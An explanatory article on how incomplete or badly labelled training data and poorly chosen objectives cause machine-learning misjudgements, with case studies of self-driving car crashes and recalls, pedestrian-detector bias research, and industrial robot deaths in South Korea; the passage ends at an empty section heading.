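# Harm from AI misjudgement caused by incomplete or badly learned data in self-driving cars, factories and online content

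## How incomplete or badly learned data lead to misjudgement

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules themselves. It suits tasks that people do easily but find hard to describe, such as telling a pedestrian from a signpost. Carmakers use it to detect people and vehicles on the road. Manufacturers use it to inspect parts and to stop machines when a worker comes too close, and online services use it to remove forbidden posts and summarise the news. The trained program, called a model, takes an input, such as a camera image, sensor reading or article, and returns a classification, prediction or decision.

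A misjudgement is a wrong output, whether or not it harms anyone. In a detection task, it is either a miss, where the system fails to flag something that is there, or a false alarm, where it flags something that is not. Many misjudgements come from the examples used to train the model. Some appear to but have another cause, which matters to whoever has to repair the system.

### How a model gets its behaviour from examples

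Suppose a factory wants a camera that stops a robot arm whenever a person enters the arm's working area. Engineers collect 50,000 photographs of the area, and people label each one "person" or "empty". The label is the answer that the model should reproduce. The photographs and labels are the training data.

The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, often millions of them. They start at arbitrary values, so the first answers are worthless. A training program runs a photograph through the formula, compares the output with the label and computes a penalty that grows with the error. It then works out, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the penalty, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. The program repeats this over all the photographs, many times, until the average penalty stops falling:

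average penalty = (penalty on example 1 + … + penalty on example n) / n

(A language model, which writes text, begins with the same procedure. Its label is simply the next word of an existing text.)

The training error is summed only over the examples in the data set, so it leaves out situations that were never photographed, and it treats every label as true. Developers don't set the model's parameters directly, and the finished formula is usually too complex for anyone to follow its reasoning. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting discrepancy between the function developers intend and the one they have specified a semantic gap. In machine learning, the data set has to serve as an implicit version of the written specification that a team would implement in ordinary software. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), a study from the German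 accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, bases its advice on data quality on this point.

A new photograph that closely resembles many training photographs will usually get the same answer they did. The model also returns an answer for a photograph unlike any of these, but no training example has constrained that answer, and it may come without a warning. Engineers can measure the model's confidence by the distance between an input and the boundary that separates "person" from "empty". According to *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, that distance has no bearing on reliability where training data are thin or absent, so a high-confidence answer about an unfamiliar scene can still be wrong.

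Testing may not expose the problem, because engineers commonly hold back part of the collected photographs as a test set, and those come from the same camera, weeks and workers as the rest. A good score is evidence that the system works in similar conditions. How well it predicts performance across the system's operating domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, depends on how well the photographs represent that domain.

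### Five sources of failure

The robot-arm camera can go wrong in five ways that all look the same to the worker whom the arm hits.

If a model learns to detect people only from photographs of them standing or walking, it may report that an area is empty when a worker kneels to pick up a bolt. The kneeling worker is a missing case, a kind of input that occurs in use but is absent or rare in the training data. Moving a model to a new setting creates many missing cases. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* gives the example of a system built to find people in social-network photos, which may not recognise workers in protective equipment. Developers can collect the missing data, but this gets more expensive as the remaining cases get rarer. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a pessimistic scenario in which the events that trigger failures have a heavy tail (very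 many kinds, each very rare). A developer may then be unable to afford to find enough of them before deployment, even after fixing every one already known.

Wrong labels can cause misjudgement even when the data include the right photographs. For example, a collection may include photographs of kneeling workers, but the people labelling it worked fast and wrote "empty" wherever only an arm or a boot showed. A model trained on those labels learns to make the same mistake. Consistent mistakes like this one do more harm than scattered ones, because scattered mistakes partly cancel out in the average, while the model learns a consistent one as part of the task. If the same people labelled the test photographs, the model also scores well on the cases it gets wrong, because its answers match their wrong labels.

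A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the model is meant to detect. Suppose the photographers took all the "person" pictures on the day shift, with an overhead lamp lit, and all the "empty" ones at night, with the lamp off. The lamp predicts the label perfectly and is a far simpler pattern than the human body, so the model can learn to detect the lamp instead of people. It would still get a near-perfect score on test pictures from the same sessions. But when a cleaner walks in at night without switching on the lamp, the model classifies the scene as empty and the arm keeps moving. Another 50,000 photographs from the same sessions wouldn't correct the error, because the lamp would still match the label in all of them.

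Drift is a change, after training, in the inputs or in the right answer. The inputs change if the plant swaps its orange vests for dark blue overalls, and they can also change with a new season, different lighting or a replacement sensor. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* calls this data drift, and calls a change in the right answer concept drift. Its example of concept drift is a model that judges how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. When the plant speeds up the machine, the safe distance grows, but the sensor readings look the same as before. A monitor that only compares new inputs with old ones would not detect the change.

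The remaining source of misjudgement is a badly chosen rule or objective, not a fault in the data. Suppose the photographs are complete, the labels are right and the model recognises people well, but the engineers, to avoid needless stops, set the arm to halt only after ten consecutive frames marked "person". At 30 frames a second, the arm keeps moving for an extra third of a second. The training objective can also be wrong, for instance if it penalises a miss no more than a false alarm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) re-examines an often-cited definition from 2016 that includes such cases. Under that definition, an accident is a case where the designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the deployed system produced harmful and unexpected results. An investigator who sees only a person in the area and a moving arm may well order more photographs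 of people, which would not help because the model already recognises people well.

### How published lists divide the same ground

Other publications classify these problems differently. *AI Fails* (Rotner, Hodge and Danley, 2020), a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, sorts 20 failures into six categories. The failures include irrelevant data, "You Told Me to Do This" (the objective problem) and people's excessive trust in a system. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, identifies eight types of risk, including system misspecification, which means a misunderstanding of a system's requirements and purpose. *The AI risk repository* (2024) is broader still, and system safety and failures make up only one of its top-level categories. The list behind *Landscape of AI safety concerns* is more practical for engineering, with entries such as inaccurate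 data labels, data drift, lack of robustness and poor model design choice.

For someone who must satisfy a regulator, the most useful recent list of risk sources is in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* by Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026). They split the articles on high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act into 87 separate obligations and had four raters classify them. Only 27 (31%) concern risks specific to AI, while the rest prescribe processes and documents. Eleven of the 27 are in the article on data. The team derived 40 risk sources from the legal text, including inaccurate labels, incomplete data and insufficiently representative data.

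Schnitzer and colleagues report that the obligations do not explicitly address drift, a shift between training data and later inputs. A provider who used the list as a checklist could therefore miss drift, even though the Act separately requires providers to identify all known and foreseeable risks. The classification also rests on the judgement of four raters at one institution. They agreed least about which obligations concern AI-specific risk, and the list depends on that question.

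### What an average leaves out

Missing cases are hard to notice because makers tend to report performance as one number. For example, a system might handle 1,000,000 situations, including 1,000 of a rare kind, and err in 40% of the rare ones but 0.05% of the rest.

| | Encounters | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare kind | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| All others | 999,000 | 0.05% | about 500 |
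| Total | 1,000,000 | about 0.09% | about 900 |

A system with an overall error rate of 0.09% can still have a much higher error rate in rare encounters. Here, about 44% of the errors fall in a thousandth of the encounters, and a person in that rare group, such as a child at night, faces an error rate 800 times that of everyone else. The overall rate also can't be used to tell which of two systems performs better in rare encounters. A rival that errs in 60% of the rare encounters and 0.03% of the others has about the same overall error rate.

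A slice is a defined subset of cases on which engineers measure performance separately, and it is hard to know which slices to define. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets that nobody had labelled. The weak subsets combined rarity, poor labels, misleading cues and subtle features. Practice may not have caught up, since *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes splitting results by recorded attributes, such as a patient's age and sex, as the current standard. This method will not reliably expose a weak group whose defining feature nobody recorded.

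Some gaps in driving data are easy to identify but hard to fill. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tagged 1,000 front-camera frames from a public driving data set by condition. Small or distant pedestrians appeared in about a quarter of the frames, but only two frames showed night or low light. A selection method that deliberately favoured risky conditions could therefore include only those two dark frames in its audit set of 200. The sample was small and the tagging crude, so the proportions are weak evidence about driving data in general, but no selection method can supply frames that nobody recorded.

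However, a weak slice may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a gap in the data. *HiBug2* (2025) compared four object detectors on street scenes and found that their worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average, which it attributes to the task itself. The overlap was only 31% for three image classifiers, and *HiBug2* suggests that the data may be the cause there. High overlap could also come from gaps in the data, since detectors trained on similar pictures would share those gaps. Still, if every available model fails on the same distant, half-hidden figures, a better sensor may help more than collecting more data.

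### Estimating what nobody has seen

The table works only for a rare kind that somebody has thought of and counted. For the kinds that appear nowhere in the data there is an old and rather surprising estimate. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published it and credited the central formula to Alan Turing. Good's setting was a naturalist who samples animals and wonders whether the next one will belong to a new species. The answer is approximately

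chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

If a log of 10,000 cases contains 120 kinds that occur exactly once, the chance is 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

The kinds of case seen only once can be used to estimate how often the next case will be of a new kind. If one case is removed from the log, its kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it was the sole example. This is true of 120 of the 10,000 cases, so the removed case would have been new 1.2% of the time. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give the formal version and note that the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to the number of cases. Random variation is a larger source of error. By the bound in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the typical error with 10,000 cases is at most about 0.8 percentage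 points, whatever the underlying frequencies. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a mathematical treatment of false statements by language models, uses the same estimator.

All of this assumes that old and new cases are drawn independently from the same source. Driving logs easily violate this assumption. Ten thousand consecutive video frames show the same few objects hundreds of times, so hardly any kind of object appears exactly once, which makes the estimate far too low. A log from one city also can't provide an estimate for another city, or for the same city once conditions there have changed.

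The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from kinds never seen to kinds with too few examples. It writes overall accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracy on well-supported and poorly supported kinds, using the same algebra as the table above. The paper divides recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities, then into 44 kinds by adding the tilt of the sensor, then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The poorly supported share rises with each division, and under a still finer one, about 95% of expected use falls into kinds with fewer than five examples. That figure reflects how finely the kinds were divided at least as much as it reflects the sensors, so interpreting it requires knowing how the kinds were defined.

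A model does not always misjudge the kinds of cases missing from its data. For example, it may have no trouble with a pedestrian whose coat is a colour that does not appear in the driving log.

### From misjudgement to harm

Most misjudgements hurt nobody. How much harm to expect from a system depends on four quantities:

expected harm = encounters × error rate × share of errors that nothing catches × severity

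Safety standards for machinery use a measure similar to this product. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* adopts their definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It breaks the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage.

The product has to be calculated separately for each slice, because the safeguards may have the same weak spots as the model. In the earlier example, there were 400 errors in the rare kind and 500 in all the others. Suppose a second check catches 99% of the ordinary errors but only half of the rare ones, because it relies on the same camera. About 5 ordinary errors and 200 rare ones get through, so the rare kind's share rises from 44% of the original errors to nearly 98% of those that get past the check. Hüger addresses a related concern by ranking slices for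 testing with weights that rise with severity, exposure, how hard the condition is to detect, and the risk that a good average leads people to trust the system too much. These weights are based on an engineer's judgement rather than measurements.

A car on a public road meets an enormous number of situations, and the people around it have not agreed to take part. An error in a single frame usually does no harm because the next frame corrects it, but an error that lasts a second or two while the car closes in on someone is dangerous. Other sensors, cautious driving or a human driver, if there is one, may still prevent harm. However, Rotner and colleagues describe how a driver who suddenly gets control back may lack the context for a quick decision. The severity of a crash rises steeply with speed. False alarms can also do harm, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a collision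 behind it.

A factory machine works in a narrower range of conditions than a car. The same workers come near it every shift, so exposure is high but predictable, and the plant can install fences, light barriers and emergency stops that do not depend on the model. Stopping is also often a safe response, unlike for a car in the fast lane. Plants typically lose this advantage through false alarms. If a robot arm halts twenty times a day for no reason, somebody will be tempted to bypass the camera. When the model inspects parts instead of guarding people, a crack it misses causes no immediate harm, but it may harm a user months later unless another inspection finds it.

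One wrong news summary can reach a million readers at once, so the number of errors is a poor measure of how many people are exposed. The error has no direct physical effect, but it can lead readers to sell a share, stop taking a medicine or believe that a named person has committed a crime. There is more time to catch the error than on a road, but the person best placed to catch it is the reader, who chose the summary to avoid reading the article and sees no sign that anything is wrong. A publisher can correct the text, but the correction will not reach everyone who read the first version.

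## What has gone wrong in self-driving cars

Most public evidence about failures of self-driving cars comes from two American agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents in depth. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. It requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. A recall is the legal procedure for reporting and fixing a safety defect, often with a software update. Makers describe the defect in a recall report, but some leave out its cause.

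Self-driving software usually works in stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a position and a class, such as "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. Developers train perception, and often prediction, on examples, but may write many planning rules by hand. Identifying which stage caused a crash requires the car's own records, which companies rarely publish.

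### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave investigators the data its software had recorded, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses these data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

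| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
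| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Radar detected the pedestrian early, when she was about 350 feet ahead, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each change in its classification disrupted its prediction of her path.

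The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An object newly classed as "other" also had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but each change of class erased the record of her movement. When she stayed in one class long enough for a new record to build up, the software combined it with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

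Even if Uber's software had classified the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It was not designed to account for jaywalkers, so it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from her speed, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had classed the woman as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and that plan no longer worked. Uber's engineers had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. When it ended, the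 software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake at full force only if that could still prevent a collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The one-second pause is the most striking part of this sequence, but removing it alone would have changed little. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Reaching the cap would have taken 7/5 = 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2. Braking that built up at the permitted rate for the whole of that time would have reduced the speed by

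½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s

or about 8 mph, from 43 mph. An earlier prediction of her path would have been worth far more. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. This was the company's own simulation of an accident that it already knew in detail, so it is weak evidence about how the revised software would handle other pedestrians.

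Volvo also simulated the crash with the SUV's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Without any action by the driver, the braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked.

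The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures and poor oversight of operators. The NTSB published no analysis of the data Uber used to train its classifier. Too few training pictures of people walking bicycles at night might explain why the classifications kept changing, but this is a guess.

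Uber's test fleet had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies acting as jaywalkers. But the software was not designed to account for jaywalking, and more driving would not have changed that. After the crash, Uber changed the prediction software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and so that it kept an object's recorded positions when the object's class changed. Uber also stopped suppressing braking and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

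### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a unit of General Motors. According to Fortune (2023), the Cruise car stopped but still hit her. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car pulled over to the right to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She was left critically injured and pinned under a tyre.

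Pulling over is a reasonable response to many minor collisions, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. It was dangerous here because it depended on correctly judging what the car had hit and where that person now was. NHTSA quotes Cruise's recall as saying that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Sensors high on a car may have a poor view of someone in that position, in which case more training data would not help much.

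The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise identified the faulty component as its collision detection subsystem, but the cause field in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) contains only the letters "NR". That entry does not show whether a learned classifier misjudged the impact or a hand-written threshold was wrong.

Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, Fortune reported. If that estimate is roughly right, Cruise was unlikely to encounter such a crash in testing. An engineer could still have foreseen it by asking what the pull-over rule would make the car do if a person were under it.

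### Waymo and unusual objects

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has recalled its software several times after its cars encountered something unusual. The underlying faults differed considerably from one recall to the next.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle that left it across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The cars had detected the pickup but wrongly predicted how it would move. In its public account of February 2024, Waymo attributed the error to the persistent mismatch between the directions in which the pickup and the tow truck were facing. Vehicles usually move in the direction they face, and a prediction model can learn this from ordinary traffic, which rarely includes vehicles towed at odd angles. Such cases may therefore have been missing from the training data, though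 Waymo did not publish how it had trained the model.

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo issued a recall the next month and gave two reasons. The software had assigned the pole a low damage score, which indicates how much harm hitting an object would do, and the map did not mark the hard edge of the roadway there. On this account, the car detected the pole but its planner gave too little weight to avoiding it, so the fault was in the planner's objective. Waymo corrected the score and the map.

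A third recall, in May 2025, covered about 1,200 vehicles and followed 16 low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or detected them and discarded the readings as noise. A failure to detect them is plausible because thin objects such as chains return few lidar points and fill few pixels. But a car may also discard a chain it has detected, because a planner that stopped for every faint reading would hardly move.

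On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood in San Antonio swept the car away and that no one was injured. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank.

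The car detected the water and slowed, so its perception had clearly worked in part. The decision rule may have failed by letting the car continue when the software had enough information to stop. Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", and the depth of water does not depend on the speed limit, which suggests that the planner followed a different rule on fast roads. But a camera can show water without showing how deep it is, and the word "potentially" is also consistent with a system that recognised the flood but underestimated it. A faster approach also leaves less time to judge depth. The decision rule seems the more likely cause, but the recall report does not give enough detail to confirm it.

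On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. This restriction does not show which part of the software failed, because it works whichever part was at fault. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May 2026.

Waymo left the same question open in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, where it attributed the defect to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. Repairs may also not work. NHTSA suspects this of the repair Waymo made after its cars passed stopped school buses.

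### Tesla, red lights and wrong-way driving

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into traffic violations by cars with Full Self Driving (FSD) engaged. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Many of the reports are owner complaints, which NHTSA had not yet verified.

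Most of the reports fall into two groups. In the first, the car entered an intersection against a red light. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of this kind, and six crash reports from Tesla in which the car then collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes injured someone. In the second group, the car moved into an opposing lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road, despite the signs. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports of this kind. Some complaints alleged more than one kind of violation, so the figures cannot be added together.

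In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely before it moved off, so it had probably detected the red light. The software may then have misread a change in the signal, taken a green light for another lane as its own, or planned wrongly with the right information. However, some owners complained that the car's display showed the wrong signal, which suggests that the software misperceived the light, and there may well be more than one fault.

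Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action to fix the problem there. A failure that recurs in one place is unlikely to be random. The cause could be an unusual arrangement of signals with nothing similar in the training data, or an error in the map. These causes would need different repairs, and a repair at one intersection might not fix the problem at similar ones.

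In *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked for a timeline of each crash showing how the software classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether its perception was accurate and whether it conflicted with map data. NHTSA also asked how many miles cars had driven with the system engaged. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, but without the mileage nobody can calculate a rate of incidents or compare it with the rate for human drivers.

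In January 2026 Tesla asked NHTSA for more time, saying that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to review by hand. The agency extended the deadline for some of the answers to 23 February (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation was still running in March 2026, alongside a separate one into the system's performance in poor visibility (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA's list of investigations opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026 doesn't include an upgrade to an engineering analysis, the next stage, and the agency has not announced a cause.

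The misjudgement is clearer in a smaller recall of a driver-assistance system. Parashuraman and Singh Pardesi (2025) reported that Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, updated the software of certain 2025 vehicles in September 2025 after the system misclassified a slow-moving vehicle and the driver failed to maintain control. A misclassification is a failure of perception, but that does not explain why it happened. Slow vehicles might have been rare in the training data, or the sensors might have measured the speed badly.

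### Avride in Texas, 2026

Avride runs test vehicles in Texas and has carried paying passengers in Dallas through the Uber app since December 2025. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride's driving system, which the agency estimated to be in 200 vehicles. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) counts 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with an operator in the driver's seat, and one alleged minor injury.

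NHTSA's investigators watched video of each crash and saw cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for stopped or slow-moving vehicles ahead, fail to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects partly blocking the lane. The agency suggested "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" as an explanation. This describes how the cars drove, but the video can't show whether the software failed to detect a vehicle in the next lane or detected it and expected it to give way.

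Avride filed a recall in August for 223 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride said that "scenario-dependent constraints" could lead the system to make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". Confident errors would fit a trained model faced with unfamiliar inputs, but Avride did not mention training data, and "scenario-dependent constraints" could describe almost any fault that appears only in some situations.

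Avride's software updates are more informative, but they do not reveal the original fault. They restricted sideways manoeuvres, enforced limits on which lanes the car may enter and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. Adding such rules around the driving decision would be the natural way to repair a bad rule, but an engineer might also add them to contain a prediction model that could not be quickly retrained.

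Avride had finished installing these updates by 27 April, before the investigation opened. However, its recall report describes a defect only in sideways manoeuvres. NHTSA also described crashes in which cars ran into stopped vehicles or stationary objects ahead, and a limit on lane changes would not prevent those. Avride reported 21 incidents, while NHTSA had counted 16 crashes.

The human safeguard did not work well here either. Avride acknowledged that the manoeuvres could happen too suddenly for the operator to prevent a collision. In Tempe the operator had time to react but was looking at her phone, whereas even an attentive operator in an Avride car might have been unable to prevent a collision. In August Avride was still installing a further update that warns the operator of a possible collision.

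### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Accident reports rarely show whether a system is worse at detecting some people than others, because each concerns one or a few victims. Researchers have used labelled street photographs to measure this. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) had people sort the pedestrians in a large American driving data set into lighter and darker skin tones. They found that standard detectors of the time scored about five percentage points lower on average for the darker group. Neither time of day nor pedestrians being partly hidden explained the difference.

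Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images, in a study later published as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They labelled the images for age (20,115 labels), gender (16,070) and skin tone (3,513). The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The first version of the paper also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between lighter and darker skin, which grew in low light and low contrast, but the summary of the later version no longer features it. The evidence is therefore much firmer for the age gap than for the skin-tone gap, which also rests on far fewer labels.

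The gap in detection between children and adults may come from the training data, or from children being harder to detect because they fill fewer pixels than adults at the same distance. Researchers could test this by comparing children with adults who appear at the same height in the image. If the gap persists, the training data are the most likely cause.

These were research models that worked from single camera images. Commercial robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar and follow an object over many frames, so the percentages do not apply to them. Lidar supplies its own light and should be much less affected by skin tone or darkness. The results are still good reason for a buyer or regulator to ask for detection rates by age and lighting, measured on the complete system.

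In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, published night-time tests of automatic emergency braking in three production cars. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit a pedestrian dummy in 84% and 88% of the runs, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda were less likely to slow down when the dummy's clothing had reflective strips, which help human drivers see people. The institute tested whole cars, so it could not determine whether the training data, the sensor or the braking rule was at fault. The Subaru's result shows that an ordinary car's equipment was sufficient for the task.

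### What caused each failure

A badly chosen rule or objective is the only one of the five sources of failure that published evidence firmly supports in any of these cases. No agency or maker has attributed any of the cases to wrong labels, a shortcut or drift. This is weak evidence that such faults are rare in self-driving cars, because an investigator can find a bad rule by reading the software's design and logs, as the NTSB did, but needs the training data to find a wrong label or a shortcut. No one has published an analysis of the training data for any of these crashes.

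| Case | What the evidence shows | Source of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Software discarded recorded positions, made no provision for jaywalkers and suppressed braking | Badly chosen rule; cause of the changing classes not established |
| Cruise, 2023 | Software misjudged the type of impact, then pulled over | Not established |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Software detected the pickup but mispredicted its movement | Not established; missing case likely |
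| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Damage score too low; map lacked the road edge | Badly chosen objective, with a map error |
| Waymo, gates and chains, recall of 2025 | Cars hit thin or unusual barriers at low speed | Not established |
| Waymo, standing water, 2026 | Car detected the water, slowed and went on | Not established; badly chosen rule likely |
| Tesla, red lights and wrong-way driving | Reports of violations, some after a complete stop | Not established |
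| Rivian, slow vehicle, 2025 | Software misclassified the vehicle | Not established |
| Avride, 2026 | Cars changed lanes into others and hit objects ahead | Not established |
| Research detectors, children | Higher share of misses than for adults | Not established; missing cases or a harder task |

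## What has gone wrong in factories

Factories use learned models mainly to inspect products with cameras, predict machine breakdowns and detect people near robots. Who an error harms depends on the use.

| Use | Who suffers from a miss | Who suffers from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Product inspection | The customer who gets the defective part, and anyone it later injures | The manufacturer, which scraps or rechecks a good part |
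| Failure prediction | The manufacturer, whose line stops, and sometimes workers near the machine | The manufacturer, which pays for needless maintenance |
| Detecting people | The worker in the machine's path | The manufacturer, which loses production, and later the workers, if someone disables the sensor to keep the line running |

Official records cover injuries but seldom describe the software involved. Defects that cameras miss and breakdowns that nobody predicted rarely become public. The evidence on inspection and failure prediction therefore comes mostly from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test data that researchers use to compare methods.

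### The robot death in South Korea

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, a county in the south of South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that this one worked. The robot's arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

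The first reports blamed the death on a misjudgement by the robot. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) cited the Yonhap news agency as saying that the robot had apparently failed to tell the worker from the boxes. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* presented this as fact. If this were right, the robot's training data might have lacked examples of people.

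Police rejected that account on 9 November. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the Goseong police station says that the machine "wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot" and only moved boxes onto pallets. A second officer, who spoke anonymously, said that it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security footage indicated that the man had moved close to the robot with a box in his hands, which the officer thought had probably triggered it. Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, for the Associated Press, reported that early evidence pointed to human error rather than a problem with the machine.

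On this evidence, the death did not involve a learned model. The robot's sensors probably detected the box correctly, and nothing in these reports suggests that they could detect a person. A device that stopped the arms when someone came within reach might have helped, but better training data would not have. The police were still looking for technical defects when they spoke two days after the death, so their statements are not a technical finding, but they are much better evidence than the early headlines.

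Another robot killed a worker in the same county in September 2026. A packing robot at a food factory had stopped, and two workers went underneath to check it. According to Seoul Shinmun's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (2026), police believe one came out, assumed the other had followed and restarted the machine. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reports instead that the plant told everyone to leave and then failed to notice a man still tidying products on a pallet. In both accounts someone restarted the robot with a worker inside, and neither mentions a sensor that should have detected him. The investigation was still open at the end of September.

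### Other injuries in public records

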